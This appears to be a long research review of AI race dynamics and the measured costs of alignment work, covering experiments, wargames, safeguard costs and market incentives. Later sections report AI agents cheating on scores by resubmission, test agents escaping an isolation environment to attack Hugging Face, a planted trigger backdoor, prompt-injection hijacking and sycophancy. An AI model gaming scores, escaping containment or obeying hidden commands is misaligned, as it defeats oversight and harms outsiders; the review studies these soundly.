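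The word "Drives" in the paper's title implies a cause, which the experiment can't establish because it didn't randomly assign players to be behind. Under the rules, a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent, and a player who was one step behind had chosen it exactly two fewer times. Habitually careful people were therefore more likely to be behind, which could hide a real tendency to become reckless when losing. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of habitual caution.

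The same rule explains why race winners played Unsafe more on average than losers did. In any race without a tie, the player who chose Unsafe more often always won, so the difference isn't evidence that being in front makes people careless.

### A model with four strategies

To explain the copying, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which every player follows one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe, and both then repeat the opponent's last move. The model starts from what each strategy earns against each of the others. In a simulated population of 100, players sometimes compare their earnings with another player's and tend to adopt the strategy that earned more. Occasionally, a player switches strategy at random.

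Always Unsafe became most common with the 10% cap, the aggressive opener with the 60% cap, and Conditionally Safe with the 90% cap. Always Safe never did well, because a single Unsafe move can beat it. In a nine-round race with the 90% cap, a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies an opponent who always plays Safe wins by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback. This approach is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

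Conditionally Safe did well at the highest cap because of how it fares against an opponent who always plays Unsafe. It finishes half a step behind and loses the prize, but it avoids the setback and keeps about 17 points from the rounds, whereas playing Unsafe from the start would earn only about 7. Following close behind a reckless leader is therefore safe in this game, but it would not be if the leader's failure could hurt everyone.

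The model shows how aggressive opening moves and copying can persist among people who have no particular preference for risk. It fits the data only loosely. With the researchers' standard settings, nearly everyone in the model plays Unsafe at the two lower caps and almost nobody does at the highest, while the rate of Unsafe play among real participants stayed between 56% and 64%. To improve the fit, Domingos and Han cut the influence of higher earnings to a two-hundredth of its standard value and made random switching more common. The model supports the finding about copying, but it provides no evidence on the claim about falling behind, because none of its four strategies responds to who is ahead.

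### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Most were among their makers' smaller, cheaper models. The researchers sorted the human players into four rough types and checked how many of each model's games resembled the "cautious starter" type. They also trained a classifier to predict each group's next move and measured which information it relied on most.

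| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Games resembling a cautious starter | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | Opponent's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | Gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | None stood out |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | Risk cap |
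| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | Risk cap |

Several models followed something close to a fixed rule. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. Its overall rate of 33% is consistent with playing Unsafe only in the third of races that had the lowest cap. Under the payoffs above, that is also the best policy for two players who can count on each other to follow it, as two copies of one model more or less can. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time regardless of the cap. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest cap, 72% at the middle cap and 54% at the highest.

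People were much more varied. Pham and colleagues had a program group similar games without telling it what to look for. It found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average rate as people, but the classifier could barely predict its moves, and knowing its opponent's last move helped little.

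Pham and colleagues added a sentence to some models' prompts describing their company executive's attitude to risk, on a six-step scale. This sentence could outweigh every other influence on how a model played. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The gamble that human players picked before the race had almost no connection with how they played.

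The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the groups grew, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results are weak evidence about whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

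In these larger races, GPT-5-nano with no description of the executive chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the scoring, since a player that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

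Language models are poor stand-ins for the people who run AI companies, because one sentence or a change of model shifted the results so much. The human data are better evidence, but the setting was still very different from the AI industry.

### Two pounds and an anonymous rival

Participants in the human experiment received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. People may take more risks with so little money at stake, but they may also care less about winning a small bonus than an executive cares about a company's survival. Larger stakes could therefore make people more or less cautious, so the 58% rate of Unsafe choices can't be used to estimate how often developers skip safety work.

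It matters more that a setback cost the reckless winner only their own earnings and harmed nobody else, because the alignment work most likely to go unused protects outsiders. A company that bears only part of the damage has less reason for caution than these participants had. On the other hand, some people who would gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with a stranger's. Domingos and Han list the focus on private risk as one of the study's limitations.

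Anonymity removed most of the pressures that might restrain a real developer. The players couldn't talk, make an agreement or build a reputation that would outlast the race. They had no staff to resign in protest, no customers and no regulator. But they had better information than companies do, because they saw each rival's choice immediately and knew for certain whether it was safe. A developer usually has to guess how much testing a competitor has done, so it may take risks to match a rival that is actually being careful, or fail to notice that a rival is being reckless.

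The experiment also doesn't directly test how laggards behave. Both players started level and had the same abilities, whereas a company that is behind in AI usually has less money, computing power or talent, or started later. Domingos and Han studied whether a careful player loses patience on seeing a rival pull ahead, not whether a shortage of resources makes a developer cut safety. That may be closer to the position of a cautious leader losing its lead than to that of a struggling newcomer.

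### Games played by policy experts

Role-playing games include some of what the experiment left out, since players can negotiate, threaten each other and draw on professional knowledge. The best-documented is Intelligence Rising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

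Axios reports that sides that think they are losing these games sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Neither the experiment nor the race models include that option. If it is realistic, a leader deciding whether to hurry or hold back has to consider the chance of being attacked as well as the chance of being overtaken.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A weakness of the method is that the course of a game partly reflects its designers' beliefs, as when the moderator decided what the export ban would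 lead to. The method also lacks a comparison group, and the published lessons depend on what facilitators noticed and remembered.

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises that last about two hours. Rich Girven, writing for RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, counts 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios, played by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants play senior US national security officials at a meeting. They first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company reports that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

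Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI development or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

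Predd and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so the exercise can't show that fear of China caused the preference for speed. But participants who faced the same rival and the same news did disagree about whether to race. In most of the race models, the size of the prize and the harm from a disaster are fixed numbers that everyone knows. In the exercise, participants had to estimate both, and they also argued over whether the technical claims they were given were true.

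Other exercises bear less directly on whether developers skip safety work. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior German, Dutch and French officials act as cabinet members in an AI-related crisis. This tests how governments respond after something has gone wrong. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* recounts a game based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. A dozen people took roles that included the US president and a rogue AI, and one player represented everyone working on AI safety. In games like these, the players have no product to ship and no investors to answer to, so showing restraint has no consequences for them outside the game.

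## Measurements of what alignment and safeguards cost

In the race models, the modeller picks a number for how much a developer gives up for safety. Researchers have measured parts of that loss for real techniques, usually as the drop in an AI model's test scores after a safety step.

Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are easy to compare, but they can leave out much of what a safeguard costs the developer. A safeguard may need extra computing power every time someone uses the model. It may also make the model refuse harmless requests, which annoys customers. Staff have to design the technique, prepare data for it and check that it works, which may delay the release. Benchmarks usually record none of this, and they can also miss lost performance in skills they don't test.

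A drop in score also means little unless we know how much safety the developer gained in return. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of some resource a given method needs to bring a given model to a fixed safety target. One can measure it by the number of distinct failures a fixed search finds, by the training data or computing power needed to reach the target, or by the ability the model has lost once it gets there, which is the only one of these measures usually called the alignment tax.

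### What refusal training does to reasoning

Some of the largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two datasets: their own, DirectRefusal, in which the working before each refusal is always the same short sentence, and SafeChain, in which the working is long and varies with the question. They measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

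| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model scoring lower than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 8 points, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

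The training took very little compute, about 10 minutes on eight high-end chips with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. Nearly all of the measured downside was lost performance.

Large developers may not face losses this big. Huang and colleagues trained the model to imitate example answers. They did not use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, and they say their results may not carry over to that method. They also did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests. Their harmfulness score may also be too strict, since one question they count as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

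Later work suggests that much of the loss came from the choice of training examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that a model loses ability when it has to imitate text unlike its own. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. With the original DirectRefusal examples, the average reasoning accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the restated examples it fell only to 48.7%, and the model's average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. With another dataset, restating the examples recovered only 3.4 points. Across the three datasets, the remaining loss in accuracy was between 9 and 16 points.

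The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* changes how training adjusts the model. Training moves a model's parameters in small steps, and each safety step has a direction, *g*. Part of *g* may run along directions that matter for general abilities. The method estimates those directions from a small sample of general tasks and stores them in a matrix, *U*. It then steps along

*g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

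which is *g* with the overlap removed. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7%. It needs some extra computing to keep *U* up to date, and the protection is only approximate because it assumes that each step is small. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries the reinforcement learning that Huang and colleagues left out, rewarding the model for answers that pass automatic checks.

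### How one safeguard became cheaper

Constitutional Classifiers are models that Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from early 2025, stopped 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests. The January 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

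*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains where the saving came from. The original design checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic first replaced it with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its request, which caught more but used 50% more compute. The company then added a lighter first check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to that classifier. The first check can be less accurate because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

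In an intermediate version, the first stage was a separate model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average for the whole system was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage used about 77% of that.

The final version replaced the small model with a probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the first stage now adds almost no computation and passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, the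 average computation is about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous 0.43. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores, and refuses fewer than one in a hundred of them.

| Version | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
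| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Only part of the improvement came from the two-stage design. A newer, more efficient version of the compute-intensive classifier cut compute by a factor of three on its own. The two-stage design also did not cause the fall in refusals from 0.38%, because the build of the original design that Anthropic used for this comparison already refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version refuses slightly more than the two before it. The evidence that the final version is also the hardest to defeat is thin, because its figure in the last column is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

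Even so, the overhead of this safeguard fell by more than 95% in about a year. A developer that rejected it in early 2025 because of the 23.7% overhead no longer has that reason. A developer that waited would have avoided the higher overhead, which is one advantage of arriving late, but its model would have lacked the protection in the meantime.

### Changing what a model reads

Developers can also intervene earlier, by filtering the text that a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first checked documents against a list of keywords, and about 92% contained too few to be flagged. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents from the final stage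 of training and restored the harmless ones.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests, but they scored at chance on questions about hazardous biology that they had to complete without a list of options. They still lacked much of this knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Earlier protections for open-weight models, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. Durability matters because a developer can't screen what people do with an open-weight model after its release.

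The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but the whole filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* gives a figure of about 20,000 chip-hours for training a model of the same size on a similar amount of text. Compared with that figure, filtering took about 14% as much chip time as training. The keyword stage runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have stood idle for part of the run, and a better-organised filter could probably use less chip time. A developer also needs to filter a dataset only once, however many models it trains on it.

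The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when given a document containing it, and no defence in the study withstood retraining and such documents together. The models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions and took only simple question-answering tests. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Filtering is therefore a safeguard and would not align a model. A developer that has already trained its model would have to start again to use it.

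*Alignment Pretraining* tested the opposite approach, adding text. The researchers generated stories, articles and other documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well, and made these about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit persisted after later training, with rates of 34% and 9% when both models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

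The average score on seven ability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the changes varied widely between benchmarks. For the model trained on the documents throughout, two scores dropped by 11 points and one did not change. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

If training time grows in proportion to the amount of text, 1% more text adds about 200 chip-hours to a run of 20,000. The researchers found that trying out different documents doesn't require a new run each time, which would be far more expensive. Adding the documents in a short extra stage after the main training brought the final model's misaligned choices down to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included from the start. A developer could therefore apply the technique to a model it already has. The main doubt is whether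 a model's choices between two written options predict what a capable system would do, and these models were too weak to test that.

### How the cost of corrections grows with size

A developer deciding whether to adopt a technique needs to know what it will cost on its next, larger model. Canale treats this as a relationship to measure separately for each kind of failure:

*B*(*N*) = *aN*^α

Here *N* is the size of the model, *B* is the burden of correcting the failure, and α sets how fast the burden grows with *N*. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to *N*, correction takes a shrinking share of the budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

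In a preregistered study, Canale used the same method to correct several failures in open-weight Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent α describes how the computing needed for a correction changes with model size. For false answers to factual questions, α was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about 10% less computing. For answers that favoured things like seeking power or avoiding shutdown, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, the estimate was 0.89, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether α is above or below 1.

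Within this range of sizes, a developer whose model is a tenth as large as a rival's would spend about 3.3 times as large a share of its budget on correcting the power-seeking answers. That share fell with size mostly among the smaller models, though, and among the largest ones spending on correction may have grown about as fast as the budget.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour in five of the models, which made them reply with a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appeared. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The planted behaviour was artificial and the method could not edit it directly, but the result suggests that correcting a known failure can take much less training than dealing with one that nobody has found.

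The measurements leave out the work of finding failures and the testing, which took 45% to 71% of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters and up. If the rest of the time went on training, the total was about 1.8 to 3.4 times the chip time for training alone. A developer that budgets only for the correction will run short, and testing is easy to cut when time is tight because the model performs just as well without it.

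### AI agents as alignment researchers

Skilled staff are another large expense, and AI may be making their work cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to try next. A separate check excluded methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

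For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher costs $150 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $128 excludes the chips on which the agents tested their methods.

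The comparison is biased towards the agents because they could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the humans submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could build the tests and refine the most promising methods, with agents doing the search in between. People or other models also have to monitor the agents, because 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

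In an early trial on a much larger model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, so the result does not mean that 60 hours of an agent's time can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

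If these results hold up, a shortage of alignment researchers will be a weaker excuse for skipping the work, at least for failures developers can already measure. Building a good test for a new failure still takes skilled people.

### Who can spread the cost

The extra computing for a classifier grows with use, so a developer with few customers pays little. Research, training data and testing cost about the same however many customers there are. If *F* is a safeguard's fixed cost, *R* is what the developer spends on running its models and *c* is the extra running cost as a share of *R*, then the safeguard adds

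*c* + *F*/*R*

to the running bill. Suppose that *F* is $1 million. With the 23.7% running cost of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay 23.8% more, and one that spends $10 million would pay 33.7% more. At a running cost of 1%, the figures are 1.1% and 11%. The cheaper design helps both developers, but the small one's burden goes from 1.4 times the large one's to 10 times.

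The fixed costs of the new classifiers are considerable. The paper describing them has 29 authors, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final version, which would come to about $260,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. The probe also reads the internal calculations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. This is harder on a lagging developer whose models soon become outdated, because it has less time to earn the money back.

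A late developer can avoid some fixed costs by copying. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and training data, *Alignment Pretraining* released its synthetic documents, and Chen and colleagues published their agents' code and tests. The late developer then only has to fit the technique to its own model and check that it works. Checking can be the larger of these two costs, as Canale's chip time shows.

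Delay is harder to measure. Filtering for a day and a half or running agents for 60 hours would hardly matter in most races, but those times are for steps that already work. None of these studies measures how long a developer would have to hold back a release if testing found a problem. In Gan's race model, time is the main thing that a hurried lab refuses to give up, so delay may matter most to such a lab, but nobody has measured it well.

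### Systems more capable than any yet tested

Most of these figures come from open-weight models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exceptions are Anthropic's classifiers and the trial on Claude Opus 4.8. All the figures concern failures that people already know how to recognise. Much more capable systems might hide their failures or do work that people can't judge, and nobody has measured what it would cost to align such a system.

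Measurements on small models may underestimate the cost of correcting even those failures that people can see. Suppose correcting one kind of failure costs 99*N*^0.5 and correcting another costs *N*^1.2, where *N* is 1 for the smallest model. The second kind makes up only 1% of the total for the smallest model, so a researcher could easily ignore it. For a model a thousand times larger, the first kind costs about 3,100 and the second about 4,000. Canale proves that whenever the total is a sum like this, a single curve fitted to small models will underestimate the cost for large ones. Whether the costs of correcting real failures add up this way is unknown. In the same study, correcting one failure sometimes helped with another, which would make the total smaller.

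Automated research may also slow down as the failures get harder. Chen and colleagues' agents learned quickly because each trial needed only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. In 48 hours, an agent could run up to 96 half-hour trials but could not finish a single three-day trial. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where useful feedback is easier to get. For a developer in a race, alignment work would slow down as its models became more dangerous.

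## Whether customers, insurers and courts reward alignment work

Spending on alignment can pay for itself if customers prefer an aligned system or if failures cost the developer enough. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, the policy analyst Will Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has already pushed developers towards more alignment, and that companies in a hurry to release new models have strong reasons to build better tools for finding and correcting bad behaviour. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, sycophancy or help with misuse. A separate model then scores the conversation. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this an "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number engineers can keep improving.

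Petri's scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress. Rinehart connects this to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies mostly learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If so, stopping development would also stop the learning. Rinehart concedes that correction may not keep pace with capability. Trial and error also requires mistakes that people can survive and learn from.

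The scores fell during intense competition, but competition may not be the reason. Staff who worried about misalignment would have used a better measuring tool even without competition. Training models to improve a score may also improve the score more than the behaviour. Rinehart calls xAI, which competes in the same market, "a different story altogether". If competition were enough to produce alignment, xAI should have improved too.

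### How training on human feedback spread

The best historical evidence for Rinehart's view is training on human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They tested it on video games and simulated robots.

In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3 had. A company selling a model that answers questions could therefore make its product much better with little extra computation. Scores on some standard language tests fell, but OpenAI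 reduced the loss by including some of GPT-3's original training text in the extra training.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback, made it the default for paying developers in January 2022, and used the same approach for ChatGPT that November. Anthropic and DeepMind also published work on assistants trained this way in 2022. Meta, whose models were then behind OpenAI's, released the open-weight Llama 2 in July 2023, having trained the chat version on more than a million human comparisons. Meta's researchers wrote that many of them had initially preferred training on example answers, but that reinforcement learning from feedback proved very effective for its cost and time.

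The technique therefore took about five years to get from a research paper to a mass-market product, and another eight months to reach a major open-weight developer that was behind. These cases come only from companies that described their methods, so we can't use them to estimate an adoption rate for the whole industry. But they show that a developer that is behind will quickly adopt alignment work that makes its product better.

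Customers' preferences are an imperfect guide to alignment, though. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering, even though users in small trials had seemed to like it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. The states contend that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate, and if they are right, some of the traits that make a chatbot pleasant to use also make it dangerous.

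### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety profit-seeking companies would supply without being forced to. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. They could be travel agencies using it to answer customers, where a mistake such as bad legal advice about a cancellation would hurt the agency's reputation. Events happen in four stages:

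1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still has a reason to invest in safety. A safer model saves money for the firms that buy it, so they will pay more for it.

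Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data used. If the provider uses *n* examples and a firm adds *k* of its own, the firm's total safety level is

*N* = *k* + *n*^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit the firm's task less well. The firm's cost for each unit it produces is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β sets how quickly training prevents them. Each firm adds examples until the next one costs more than it saves. If the provider has already gone past that point, the firm adds none.

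Competition makes the firms more careful than they would be if they maximized the whole industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which adds little to the industry's total profits. With five firms, a β of 1 and similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas give a safety level about 1.9 times the one that would maximize industry profits. That level is also about 9% above the one that would maximize what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is profits and consumers' benefits combined.

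The provider tends to do too little safety training because it gets only part of the value it creates. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat fee and ρ is 0.5, it does a quarter of the amount that is best for the industry, as long as the firms add their own. The firms make up the difference, so the finished products are just as safe, but each firm pays for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

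With enough customers, it can be profitable for the provider to do all the safety work itself, and then nobody makes up any shortfall. With the same numbers as above, the provider would stop about 16% short of the level of safety work that is best for market welfare, though still above the level that maximizes industry profits. It would do less if it charged by the token, because per-token fees discourage firms from using the model and leave less profit to share.

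Tsoy's measure of market welfare also leaves out any accident harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes an AI model less useful. It is therefore good evidence that markets can reward preventing frequent, modest accidents that hurt the buyer, but it gives no reason to expect the same for a rare disaster that hurts everyone else.

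### What a laggard would copy and what it would leave out

Buyers notice within minutes whether a model follows instructions, and within weeks whether it is reliable. They may take longer to learn how well it resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts has good reason to care about this protection but can't easily check it before buying. Public test results would help buyers distinguish sellers with strong protection from those with weak protection, who can otherwise make the same promises.

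Buyers would hardly notice if a developer stopped filtering dangerous biology out of its training data, since this filtering mostly protects people other than the buyers, or if it stopped testing for hidden goals that might appear only in a catastrophe.

| Technique | Main beneficiary | What a laggard competing on price or openness would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Buyer, in every use | Copy it quickly |
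| Training for reliability | Buyer, over time | Copy it, especially for business customers |
| Resistance to hijacked agents | Buyer, during an attack | Invest if customers can compare products |
| Filtering out dangerous knowledge | Outsiders | Skip it unless it is almost free |
| Containing models during internal tests | Mostly outsiders | Do the minimum |
| Testing for hidden goals | Everyone, in a rare disaster | Skip it unless staff or regulators insist |

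A laggard that competes on price has less revenue from each customer to pay for the techniques in the lower half of the table. In Tsoy's extension to several providers, competition lowers access fees without changing how much each provider spends on safety, but only if customers find it hard to switch. If they can switch freely, providers cut prices until they earn nothing from serving customers and leave the market. The model also doesn't include a provider whose technology is behind.

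An open-weight release can weaken the incentive in another way. Tsoy finds that if firms use a free model only as a bargaining threat, they pay lower fees but safety spending stays the same. If they adopt the free model, nobody is selling access, so nobody earns a return on safety training that would benefit all of them, and each firm does only the safety work that is worthwhile for itself. Some users may choose an open-weight model because they can remove its refusals, so a developer trying to attract them would see a durable safeguard as a drawback.

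This way of sorting techniques doesn't explain every case. Anthropic pays for classifiers that block help with biological weapons, though few customers would miss them. It may do so because of its beliefs, its reputation or an expectation of regulation. Some techniques also belong in both halves of the table. A method that stops a coding agent from misreporting whether its program works is valuable to the buyer, and might also catch more dangerous deception. Rinehart's argument is strongest for techniques like this, because a lagging developer would pay for the wider protection even if it didn't care about it.

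### Lawsuits over harm to outsiders

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, shows how an AI developer's safety measures can fail without its customers noticing. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and attacked the platform. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and five of Hugging Face's customer datasets were accessed. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or interrupt its service.

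California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. One would expect this pattern if customers were the main source of pressure, but there is also a technical reason for it, because testers can't see what a model is capable of if it refuses dangerous tasks. The state argues that OpenAI therefore needed secure test environments and close monitoring, and had neither. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later.

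Boone quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet decided who is right.

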